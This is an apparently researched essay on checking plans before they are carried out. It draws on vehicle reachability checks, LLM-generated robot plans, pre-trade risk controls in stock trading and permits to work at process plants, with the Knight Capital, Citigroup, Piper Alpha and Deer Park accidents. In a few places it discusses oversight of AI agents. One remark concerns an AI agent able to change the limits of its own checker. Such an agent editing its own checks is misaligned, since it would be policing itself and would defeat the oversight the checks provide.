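*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared advance calculation with run-time checking on a racing car. A rival method calculated the safety of every combination of position, direction and speed in advance and stored the results in a table. This took more than 38 hours on a powerful computer for a simple model with three variables, and over 115 hours for a more realistic model with six, even with a coarser table. Each added variable multiplies the size of the table. With 50 values per variable, three variables give 125,000 entries and six give about 15.6 billion.

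The run-time method does its calculations as the car drives instead of using a table. Nearly 60 times a second, it generates 1,024 possible motions and calculates, for each, the range of states the car could be in over the next 0.6 seconds if its tyres slipped as badly as the model allows. It rejects any motion whose range touches the edge of the track. Because the method tracks only an upper and a lower limit for each variable, the calculation takes about twice as long as predicting a single path.

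With three variables, both methods avoided every collision, and the car using the precomputed table was slightly faster, at 1.04 metres a second against 0.98. With six variables, which made the problem more realistic, the car using the coarse table crashed before finishing three laps. This is fairly strong evidence for checking motions at run time, but weaker evidence about hazard analysis in general, because a HAZOP team can group states together and change the design instead of filling in 15.6 billion entries one by one.

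Gould and colleagues also ran 540 simulated trials with the check and 540 with a planner that ignored slipping. Crashes fell from 141 to 26 with the check. In 25 of those 26, the car had started so close to the edge that it probably had no safe option. Gould and colleagues suspect that the other crash happened because the method has no guaranteed fallback. It can choose a motion that is safe for 0.6 seconds but then makes a crash unavoidable. The BMW's fail-safe trajectory is meant to prevent this.

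### When a language model makes the plan

A language model can take longer to make a plan than software takes to verify it. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, rank pairs of actions for a simulated car, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". Software then translated each pair into logic and calculated all the states the car could reach while carrying it out and avoiding other vehicles. If no such state remained at some moment, the software rejected the pair and tried the next. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to make its suggestions, and the verification took 0.033 seconds.

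In one case, the researchers told the model to drive faster as the car approached a junction. The model first suggested accelerating and moving right. The check showed that the car would run out of safe places after 2.4 seconds because of the vehicle in front. The second suggestion also failed, but the third, to slow down in the same lane, passed. When the researchers added German traffic rules to the check, the third suggestion failed too, because the car could not keep a safe distance without breaking a rule against sudden braking. The car then had to use its fallback and stop.

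Four actions along the road and three across it give only 12 pairs, and software could check them all in less time than GPT-4o took to name three. With so few options, the check hardly needs to wait for a plan, and the language model's role is to choose among the safe actions. Checking every option in advance isn't practical for the pump agent, which has 164 billion possible sequences.

The check's assumptions about other drivers also mattered. The car crashed in 18 of 90 simulated runs when the check assumed that others would do the most likely thing, and in none when it allowed for everything they might do, although the two versions also looked different distances ahead. The safer version used its fallback in about 4% to 8% of time steps. Adding the traffic rules raised this to about 26%, and in the lightest traffic the car's average distance fell from 114 to 86 metres. Lin and colleagues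 explain that many runs began with the car already too close to the one in front, so it had to brake first.

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have more varied plans, and researchers have designed many checks for these plans. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) finds that most of these checks act on a proposal before the robot carries it out. One method turns generated robot programs into diagrams of their possible states and checks the diagrams against safety rules. It also proves that, under stated assumptions, verified programs remain safe when joined together. An agent that joins plan templates would need a similar proof.

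The main trouble is what a plan leaves out. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, give the example of a robot whose plan contains one step, "go to the hall". A checker that compares this with a rule against entering a construction area will pass it, although the shortest route to the hall runs through that area. Their method requires a description of everything each action may involve, including the places on the way. It then expands the plan into its full set of possible traces and checks them all:

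for every trace τ that the plan π allows, τ ⊨ φ

where φ is the safety rule. If the robot may choose between two routes and one of them is forbidden, the plan fails, unless somebody can force the robot to take the other.

Das and colleagues hid 12 dangers in a set of 28 test cases, and the expansion exposed all of them with no false alarms. The researchers then tried 14 cases with an existing planner and checker. Five ended in errors, with no verdict. Of the remaining nine, four were dangerous, and the existing checker had passed two of them. These are small numbers, and the tests used fixed maps with no physical robot. For a simple forbidden area, deleting the area from the map worked as well as the new method.

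Even so, pump 17's plan has the same flaw as the robot's. "Remove the relief valve" leaves out pump 18, just as "go to the hall" leaves out the construction area. A description of the action could include "and leave every connected pump unprotected", and software could then look up the connected pumps. Das and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only relative to the map and the descriptions.

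*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks each command before a language model turns it into robot code. The system extracts safety-related properties from the command, drawing on an international robot safety standard, and fixed rules then accept or reject the command. An accepted command gets a contract that lists what must stay true throughout, what must be true before each step, and when the robot must abort. In 230 test tasks, 30 simulated scenarios and trials on real robots, the gate let through significantly fewer defective commands and still accepted most harmless ones. The contract's abort conditions are useful only if the robot can safely abort at that point.

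### Why the checks are fast

Gould's racing car has six variables. Das and colleagues tested maps of up to 100 regions. On a map of 100 regions, with a seven-step plan and a simple two-state rule, their method has to examine at most 100 × 2 × 8 = 1,600 combinations. A stock order also has few variables, which helps explain why pre-trade controls, the automatic checks on orders before they reach the market, are even faster.

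An office agent that reorganises a company's shared files may affect thousands of documents and permissions. The harm its plan would do could depend on facts that no file records, such as a lawyer needing one of the folders in court tomorrow. Checking can also become slow as rules grow more complicated. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, reasoning in the logic that many of these checks use takes a great deal of computation in the worst case. A company's full set of policies might come close to that worst case, though a short list of driving rules does not.

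Cars also obey known physics. A car can't brake harder than its tyres allow or jump sideways, so software can calculate everywhere it could be in two seconds. No comparable law limits what people will do with an email. Chemistry does follow laws, but laboratories often exist to try reactions whose results nobody knows yet. A small change to software can affect programs that the agent has never encountered, but developers can often try the plan on a copy of the whole system, which the owner of a chemical plant can't do.

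People also largely agree on what a check on a car has to prevent. Pek and Althoff can define safety as the car not overlapping with the places where others might be. An office agent's checker needs a definition that is harder to agree on, such as what makes an email embarrassing to someone. The robot safety survey warns that a plan can pass a formal check and still not be safe in the sense the user intended, for instance because an object isn't where the rule assumed.

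### What a safe fallback is worth

A check on a car can be fast partly because it doesn't always have to finish. If the software can't verify a motion in time, the car uses a fallback it already has, so a missed deadline slows the car only slightly. The fallback also gives the car something safe to do while it waits for a slow planner. At 50 km/h, a car travels 77 metres in the 5.56 seconds that GPT-4o takes to answer. Because false alarms do little harm, engineers can set the check to reject any doubtful motion.

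Doing nothing is an easy fallback for most plans until somebody starts to carry them out. Replacing a worn seal on pump 17 can usually wait a few minutes, and perhaps until tomorrow. The pump agent's checker therefore has far more time than a car's, though its check is harder. Waiting is dangerous only if the plan is meant to remove a danger.

Once work has begun, there may be no safe way to stop or undo it. A chemist who stops work halfway through a reaction that gives off heat, and switches off the cooling, may cause the accident that stopping was supposed to prevent. In software, a backup can restore deleted files but can't make a leaked password secret again. An assistant can hold an email as a draft for an hour, but once people have read it, nobody can reliably recall it.

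Reviewers could apply the BMW's rule to such plans and approve the work only as far as the last point from which there is a safe way back. In the revised plan for pump 17, that point comes after the draining, so a reviewer could withhold approval for the rest of the job until the spare relief valve is on the bench. Dalrymple's proposal that a verifier certify a backup before every action follows the same principle. Unlike a car's brakes, which are always there, the spare valve has to be ordered. A design team can arrange many such fallbacks in advance, including spare parts, backups and a delay before emails are sent. Each one allows the run-time check to be slower or more cautious.

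### What would settle it

The vehicle results show that in about 36 milliseconds, software can check a motion against everything that other road users may legally do. It is still an open question whether time is what limits the check of a seven-step maintenance plan, but an experiment could test this. Experienced engineers would spend hours on each of several hundred plans and list the dangers, including some that depend on facts missing from the drawings. The same automated reviewer would then check every plan three times, with limits of one second, one minute and one hour, and the researchers would count the dangers it missed and its false alarms at each limit.

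If misses fell sharply when the reviewer had more time, faster computers would solve much of the problem. If misses hardly changed, the reviewer would lack information, and the owner should spend the money on sensors and a better hose log. The 40 false alarms caused by missing road rules and map data suggest the second result, but they come from one drive, and misses may have different causes from false alarms. The researchers should also interrupt some jobs at every step on a test rig to find out how often the crew can return to a safe state.

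## What can be checked in microseconds? Evidence from electronic trading

Stock markets run checks even faster than cars do. A trading program can send 1,000 orders a second, and each order is a very short plan to buy or sell a set number of shares of one company at a certain price. According to vendors, the fastest pre-trade controls take less than a ten-millionth of a second, about 600,000 times faster than the software in the BMW. They are this fast because they do very little. US brokers have had to run such controls since 2011, and regulators have published detailed accounts of two cases in which a firm's controls failed to stop very large mistakes.

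### From a trading program to the exchange

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund's trading program has to trade through a broker. The program sends an order to the broker, the broker's computers check it and pass it on under the broker's identifier, and the exchange matches it with someone else's order. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier.

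Before 2011, brokers could also let clients send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. This was called "naked" access if nobody checked the orders on the way. When the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, adopted new rules on market access, it explained that sending orders directly let clients trade faster, pay less in commissions and fees, and keep their strategies confidential. The SEC cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of the daily volume in US shares. Some brokers took a client's word that it had its own controls. Others refused to offer naked access because of the risk, but the SEC feared that competition would force them to offer it.

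A faulty program could do great damage before anyone noticed. If it repeated an order 1,000 times a second, each time for 300 shares at $20 a share, it would send 120,000 orders in two minutes, worth $720 million in total.

### What brokers must check

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, ended naked access. Its text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls designed to reject:

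- orders that would take a client, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders;
- orders that break regulations which apply before entry, such as a halt in trading.

The controls must stop a bad order before it enters the market. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rules out letting the order through and then trying to cancel it, because the exchange might execute it first.

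The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can buy the software from an independent vendor, but it can't rely on software from the client, who would then "be policing itself", as the SEC put it. A broker may hand some regulatory checks to a client that is also a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but it can't hand over the financial limits. An AI agent that could adjust the limits in its own checker would also be policing itself, which this part of the rule is meant to prevent.

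The broker must review how well its controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The EU has similar requirements. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) assigns different risks to checks before a trade, alerts during trading and controls afterwards. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms to limit the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages they send. Exchanges must also check price, value and size themselves, under a provision that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reproduces in *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*.

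Firms can enforce a limit with a hard block, which stops the order and which the trader can't override, or a soft block, which shows a warning that the trader can override. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing on these controls in February because national supervisors were applying the rules differently. The briefing makes hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

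### One order, six comparisons

Suppose a client's program sends an order to buy 2,000 shares at $20.10 each when the market price is $20.00. The limits below are invented, but the checks are typical.

| Check | What the software compares | This order | Stored limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of shares | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Value | Shares × price | $40,200 | $250,000 |
| Price band | Distance from the market price | 0.5% | 5% |
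| Duplicates | Identical orders in the past second, including this one | 1 | 5 |
| Message rate | Messages from this client in the past second | 180 | 500 |
| Credit | Value of the client's orders so far today, plus this one | $3,040,200 | $5,000,000 |

The order passes all six checks. Each check takes at most a little arithmetic and one comparison with a stored number. Even the credit check doesn't have to go back through the day's orders, because the software keeps a running total and adds each new order to it.

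The checks on size and value catch orders with too many zeros, but they can miss an order with the price and quantity swapped. In the SEC's example, someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 enters 2 shares at $2,000. The size is tiny and the value is still $4,000, so only the price band would stop the order.

Duplicate orders are harder to define. Some clients repeat an order deliberately, and brokers told the SEC that they would struggle to set a limit that didn't block legitimate trades. The SEC's answer was to take each client's usual trading pattern into account. Someone has to study that pattern beforehand, but the software then only has to count repeated orders.

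None of the six comparisons involves a prediction. The software doesn't work out how the purchase will move the price, what else the client owns or whether the trade makes sense. Checking pump 17's plan meant considering 49 deviations and knowing something about pumps 18 and 19, whereas here somebody has already reduced the check to six numbers.

### How fast the checks run

Ordinary processors can make these comparisons quickly, but the fastest trading firms use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. *FinHardBench* (2026), a test of how well language models design such circuits, describes risk checking as one step between receiving market data and sending an order. FPGAs have predictable delays of under a microsecond, which general-purpose processors can't match.

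The precise figures for risk checks come from vendors. NanoSpeed advertised checks on quantity, value and price in under half a microsecond, according to WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE*. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA* gives a figure of under 60 nanoseconds (0.06 microseconds) for a later product. NanoSpeed also told A-Team Insight that an order gateway with built-in risk checks took a constant 220 nanoseconds, even at 500,000 messages a second.

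A test by STAC, a benchmarking organisation, makes these claims at least plausible. Another company's FPGA system took an average of 76 nanoseconds from the end of a sequence number in the incoming market data to the start of the outgoing order. The test did not time risk checks in particular, but it shows that such chips can do useful work in under 100 nanoseconds.

The speed matters because delay was one of the main objections to the rule. Some firms warned the SEC that compulsory checks would slow trading, and one thought the delays could ruin the business model of certain brokers and options traders. The regulator accepted that the rule would reduce speed and liquidity somewhat, but thought the protection justified this. *Hardware Speeds Pre-Trade Risk* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that by September 2012 the chief technology officer of Fixnetix, which sold checking hardware, was claiming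 that the industry no longer had to choose between speed and risk.

### When acceptable orders add up

Suppose the client's program malfunctions and keeps sending orders like the one in the table, each for a different company's shares, at 400 a second. Every order passes the checks on size, value and price. No two are identical, and the message rate stays below 500 a second. The credit check passes the first 49 orders and, after an eighth of a second, rejects the fiftieth, which would take the day's total to $5,010,000. Without the credit check, the program would send 48,000 orders worth about $1.9 billion in two minutes, each of which would pass the other checks.

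The cumulative check has the form

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≤ L

where each v is the value of an order and L is the limit. Matrix Executions (2022), a broker, describes a daily limit of this kind. Once a client reaches it, the broker rejects any order that would increase the total, and the limit resets overnight.

The hard part is deciding what to count toward the limit. Some firms wanted to count only completed trades, but the SEC insisted on counting orders as they enter the market because losses can build up quickly. This overstates the risk of strategies that cancel most of their orders, so a broker may multiply each order's value by its estimated chance of execution. If that chance is 5%, a $5 million limit allows $100 million of open orders. If the market suddenly falls and half of them execute, the client ends up with $50 million of shares, ten times the limit. The SEC expects brokers to keep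 testing the accuracy of such models.

Another difficulty is that a client may trade on several exchanges at once. In the SEC's example, a broker gives a client a limit of $1 million across five exchanges. The broker can set a separate limit of $200,000 at each, so that no exchange needs information from the others. But the broker then can't raise the limit at one exchange when the client leaves the limit at another unused, so a client who trades on only one exchange will have orders rejected at a fifth of the full limit. The checks are simple and safe because they assume that the client has reached the maximum everywhere else, but this assumption also causes more false alarms.

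### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker whose trades, for itself and its customers, made up about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, a program for sending orders to the market, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. To join a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012, Knight wrote new code for the router. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that made Power Peg stop when a parent order was complete, and had not retested the function. When Knight installed the new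 code, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, orders with the reused flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. With no working counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders and bought or sold more than 397 million shares in over 4 million transactions. That is about 100 shares per transaction, so the orders would probably have passed a limit on the size of each order. Knight ended up with unwanted net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

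Knight had several controls, but none could stop the router:

| Control | Situation on 1 August |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | Present, but the fault came later, inside the router |
| Cap on prices more than 9.5% from the market | Did not cover the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares | Not connected to any control that could stop orders |
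| Screen showing the firm's positions | No automatic alerts, no display of the limits, and delays when trading was heavy |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Missing |
| Limit on the whole firm's exposure that would stop new orders | Missing |

If the positions built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in the first second. The router also lacked an equally simple check of whether the shares already traded, plus those in the next child order, would exceed the size of the parent order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

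Staff did receive warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and employees didn't generally read them when they arrived. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions appear in the account, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While the router kept trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and Power Peg started on those servers too.

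Knight's deeper failure was in its earlier reviews, where staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally kept using test data after an exercise. It fixed the causes of that accident but didn't look more widely for ways that its systems could send mistaken orders. A HAZOP team that applied "more of" to the router's output would have had a good chance of finding the danger, although that's easy to say in hindsight.

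Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule had been in force for about a year at the time of the accident, so Knight's losses are evidence about how good a firm's controls were under the rule, not about trading without such a rule.

### Citigroup, May 2022

At Citigroup's London business, many of the checks worked, but a trader overrode others. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader set out to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

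A further fault hid the mistake. The field that the trader used to confirm the basket's value normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system substituted −1 for the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million.

At 8:56, a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. One soft block applied to baskets over $100 million, but its warning couldn't show the basket's value because of the missing market data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. A last window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

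The FCA traced what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single orders stop some of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refuses some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspends orders after they begin to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain active until the trader cancels them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

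The execution system spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, and it would have stopped all 349 orders. London's hard blocks applied to each order separately, with a limit of $2 billion. The FCA considered that limit too high to be effective, and the 291 orders that got past the hard blocks averaged about $670 million. Another hard block, which compared an order with the stock's usual daily trading volume, would also have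 stopped the whole basket, but it covered only orders that took a different route to the market.

One of the controls that suspended orders was also too loose. It triggered only when a stock's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it for more than two years.

Other staff should have noticed the mistake, because the execution system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team that usually watched for these alerts was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't pass them on. As the market fell, the covering team phoned trading desks and looked through news services to find the cause. A third team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering team about the problem 20 minutes after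 the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the basket.

The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. It had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. Within 11 days of the accident, Citigroup added the basket limit, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, extended the volume check and returned the 15% figure to 5%. ESMA's 2026 briefing draws on a 2024 review of firms' controls, which followed a 2022 crash in Nordic share prices, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II*.

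An earlier accident at the same firm shows that blocking an order can also do harm. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the same closing price. Together, the two orders would have moved the client's holding from another bank without affecting the market, but neither was safe alone. Both exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected both. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent orders for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. They didn't see the rejected sale until afterwards. The purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

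### Who sets the limits?

Knight and Citigroup needed someone to decide, months or years earlier, which totals to compare with which limits, rather than a faster check. The market access rule leaves the choice of limit to the broker's business judgement, but the SEC's staff expect the broker to be able to show why it chose a figure and how that figure meaningfully restricts its losses. The SEC estimated that an average broker would spend about 10 hours setting its credit and capital limits and 45 hours a year reviewing and documenting its controls. Many brokers already had limits, which lowers the average, but even several hundred hours would be very little time per order.

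Firms still make mistakes with this part of the work. *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, lists current weaknesses in firms' controls. Some firms set limits that are unreasonable for their kind of business, or can't document why they chose them. Some leave certain types of order, such as orders for the closing auction, out of their price checks. Others use several control systems without considering them together, so a client can send too many messages in total by spreading them across exchanges. Some also lack procedures to make sure that temporary changes to a limit expire. The chapter doesn't give the number of firms with each weakness, but several of the weaknesses closely resemble what went wrong at Citigroup in 2022.

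FINRA also describes better practices. A firm can choose in advance a sensible substitute for missing market data, such as the last sale price when current quotes are unavailable. Citigroup's system substituted −1, which hid the trader's mistake. When an order triggers a soft block, staff can follow written steps and record their reasons for releasing it, which a supervisor can later review. This restores some human judgement at approval, but only for orders that the simple checks flag.

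An order can pass a well-chosen limit and still not be what the trader meant. If Citigroup's trader had entered a basket 50 times too large, it would have been worth $2.9 billion, still below the new $4 billion hard block. The soft block at $100 million would have triggered a warning, but the trader could have overridden it again. A reviewer who knew that the trader was hedging a client's position of about $1 billion could have seen that the basket was too big, but would have had to find out about the client first.

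A great strength of cumulative limits is that they work even if nobody has foreseen the fault. Knight's staff would not have needed to imagine Power Peg restarting on a forgotten server, because any fault that made the router trade too much would have raised the same total, and a firm-wide limit would have stopped it. This works because trading losses are all in money and can be added up. Dangers at a chemical plant are harder to add up, though the owner of the pumps could cap the number of relief valves that are off at any one time. Such a cap would contain some unforeseen faults in the agent, but it would still allow the plan for pump 17, which removes only one valve.

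## Does a design-stage study remove the need to examine each job? Evidence from process plants

At a chemical plant, a HAZOP team may have spent weeks studying the design of the pipework, but somebody still examines the job and signs a permit to work before a fitter opens a pump. The permit is a written authorisation for one hazardous job, at one place and for a limited time. Plants use both the design study and the permit mainly because maintenance changes the plant that the HAZOP team studied.

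### What maintenance takes away

In DOE's example of a HAZOP, the safeguard against a blocked pump is the relief valve on its discharge line, so a fitter who removes the valve for testing leaves the pump without that safeguard. According to Wilkins Safety's *Permits to work* (2017), which appears to reprint a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), maintenance needs a permit when people can do it only by dropping the normal safeguards, or when the work brings new hazards. Examples include welding, electrical work and entering a tank.

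A HAZOP team can study maintenance procedures too, but somebody still has to check on the day of the job whether the team's assumptions about the rest of the plant hold. Under the permit system, a named person must make this check and can refuse the job.

HSE warns that a permit is no replacement for a robust risk assessment, though it can bring the assessment "to life" for the people doing the work. That assessment belongs in the job safety analysis, a step-by-step review of the hazards of one job before it starts. A reviewer who goes through pump 17's seven steps and asks what could go wrong at each is doing a job safety analysis. Most of the other stages of a permit are checks or ways of telling people what is going on.

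### From request to hand-back

*Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, divides the life of a permit into stages. Someone requests the work, and planners write the job safety analysis and look for conflicts with other jobs. Operators then isolate the equipment from electricity, pressure and dangerous liquids.

Some isolations are much safer than others. The strongest method is to physically separate the equipment from the plant, for instance by removing a section of pipe. Closing two valves and opening a vent between them is weaker, but the vent shows whether the first valve leaks. With a single closed valve and no vent, the fitters cannot tell whether the valve holds until they open the pipe.

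The permit issuer, usually from operations, then authorises the job. *Guidelines on permit to work (P.T.W.) systems* (1993), from the oil and gas producers' association OGP, makes the issuer responsible for identifying all the hazards, cross-referencing permits for jobs that may interact, and having the site examined. The supervisor of the work must discuss the job with the issuer, brief the crew and post the permit at the site. The supervisor also signs the permit to confirm that they have understood the work, its hazards and the precautions, according to *Safe maintenance permits to work in isolation*, from Northern Ireland's safety regulator, HSENI.

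Permits expire quickly. The IChemE Safety Centre gives the example of high-risk permits that last at most 12 hours or until the end of the shift. In *Permits Around the World*, Barrett and Scott (2012) reviewed permit systems at about 90 oil, gas and petrochemical sites that they or their colleagues had surveyed for insurers. Most permits at these sites lasted between a shift and a week, normally with a new check every shift or day.

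Pump 17's revised plan could go through these stages as follows. The times are invented, and the shift changes at six in the evening.

| Stage | What happens | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Request, 10:00 | A planner asks for a new seal and a relief valve test, and identifies both items by number | The planner |
| Planning, 11:00 | The issuer and the fitters' supervisor write the job safety analysis. They find the hose to pump 18 and the open permit on pump 19 | Both |
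| Isolation, 16:00 | With pump 19 running again, operators stop pump 18, close the hose and release its pressure, then isolate and drain pump 17 and padlock the valves and switches | The operator, and a second person who checks the isolation |
| Issue, 16:30 | The issuer visits the pump, confirms that a spare relief valve is ready and explains the precautions | The issuer, then the supervisor |
| Display, 16:40 | One copy goes up at pump 17 and another in the control room, with a marker on the plant map | Nobody |
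| Suspension, 17:50 | The relief valve is still in the workshop. The supervisor makes the site safe, and the padlocks stay on | The supervisor and the issuer |
| Handover, 18:00 | The outgoing issuer tells the incoming one that pumps 17 and 18 must stay off. The incoming issuer inspects the site and reissues the permit | Both issuers and the night supervisor |
| Hand-back, 21:30 | The fitters refit the valve and clear the site. The issuer inspects it, cancels the permit, and has the locks removed and the hose reopened | The supervisor, then the issuer |

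The risk is greatest at the six o'clock shift change, because the night shift can learn that the relief valve is off only from the permit, the log or the outgoing issuer.

### Piper Alpha, July 1988

Explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people, including two members of a rescue crew. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes its findings. Investigators had little physical evidence, so the account below is the explanation the inquiry considered most likely.

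Piper Alpha had two pumps, A and B, to send condensate, a flammable liquid that forms from natural gas, into the pipeline to shore. One ran while the other was on standby. If neither had worked, the platform and two neighbouring ones would have had to shut down, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*.

That morning, staff took pump A out of service for maintenance under one permit. Its relief valve was the last on the platform due for recertification, so they also removed the valve, under a second permit. The valve sat one level above the pump, out of sight. Workers closed the open pipe with a blind flange, a solid metal plate, but fitted it loosely.

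The valve passed its test, but the crane the fitters needed to put it back wasn't available that evening, so they left the job for the next day (Scott and Bunn, Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2018). Their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how far the job had got. At the shift handover, the operators discussed the work on the pump but not the valve. Nobody mentioned the valve in the control room log or the maintenance log.

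Pump B stopped at about a quarter to ten and would not restart. The operators knew that pump A was out for maintenance, but its main overhaul hadn't begun, so starting it looked like a quick way to keep production going. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, reports evidence that a production supervisor collected pump A's permit and signed it off, and that the maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. When the operators started the pump, condensate leaked from a loose flange and ignited. As little as 30 kilograms may have escaped, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*.

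The permit for pump A showed that the pump was isolated for maintenance, but not that the relief valve was missing, that a second permit covered the valve, or that the second job had been suspended unfinished. Staff filed active permits by location, and the valve and the pump were on different levels. Suspended permits normally went to the Safety Office, so the valve's permit was probably in another room. Lloyd's Market Association's *Piper Alpha* (2025) concludes that the operators could have learned of the missing valve only by going to look.

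A design team could easily have foreseen this danger. The pump agent's designers wrote a rule against exactly this, restarting a pump while its relief valve is off, and the operators would presumably have obeyed such a rule if they had known the valve was off. A more thorough analysis of either job on its own might not have helped much, because the danger arose only from restarting the pump with the valve removed.

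One remedy is to link the jobs physically. Plants can padlock an isolation and keep the keys in a lock box. If each crew adds its own padlock to the box, nobody can reach the keys until every crew has finished. But the valve crew has to know that its padlock belongs on the pump's box. Someone can work that out in advance from the drawings.

People also regularly ignored the permit procedure. Signatures and gas test results were often missing, and the operators' representatives often suspended or closed permits without visiting the site. A visit to the valve that evening would have shown that the job was still open. Managers never independently reviewed the system. The person who monitored it reported no problems to them, and they assumed that they "knew that things were going all right". Yet a senior technician had raised concerns at headquarters that year, and the company had already pleaded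 guilty over a death partly caused by a permit failure.

A precaution for one job also weakened fire protection for the whole platform. Staff had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual so that they wouldn't start near divers in the water, which makes sense to anyone analysing the dive alone. After the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps. Company policy didn't require this practice, and an audit in 1983 had recommended ending it.

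Failures in the design made the fire far worse. The firewalls between the modules weren't built to withstand an explosion, and when the high-pressure gas pipelines burst, they fed the fire. The pipelines would have taken several days to empty, and roughly a year earlier an engineering report had warned about a large gas fire. A permit for work on a pump could not have dealt with these hazards. Cullen's 106 recommendations called for both better control of permits and a safety case in which the operator of every British offshore installation must assess its major hazards. The safety case regulations came into force in 1992.

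### Deer Park, October 2024

On Piper Alpha, the permit left out a fact about the plant, whereas at the PEMEX oil refinery in Deer Park, Texas, a crew with a permit worked on the wrong pipe. *PEMEX Deer Park* (2025), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), says the permit was for removing blinds from an isolated section of piping, which operators had already emptied of gas. On 10 October 2024, two contract workers instead partly opened a flange about five feet away, on a pipe full of pressurised hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas.

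More than 12 tonnes of hydrogen sulfide escaped. Two workers died and 13 other people were taken to medical facilities, according to CSB's *US Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release* (2026). Baker reports in *'Completely preventable' labelling error caused fatal hydrogen sulfide release at Pemex refinery* that investigators found the workers went to the wrong flange because the isolated section was inadequately labelled.

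An analysis of a plan concerns the equipment the plan names. If the crew can't tell which pipe has that name, even a perfect analysis offers little protection. An agent can make the same kind of mistake in software, for instance by deleting a live database instead of a test copy with a similar name.

### How well do permits work in practice?

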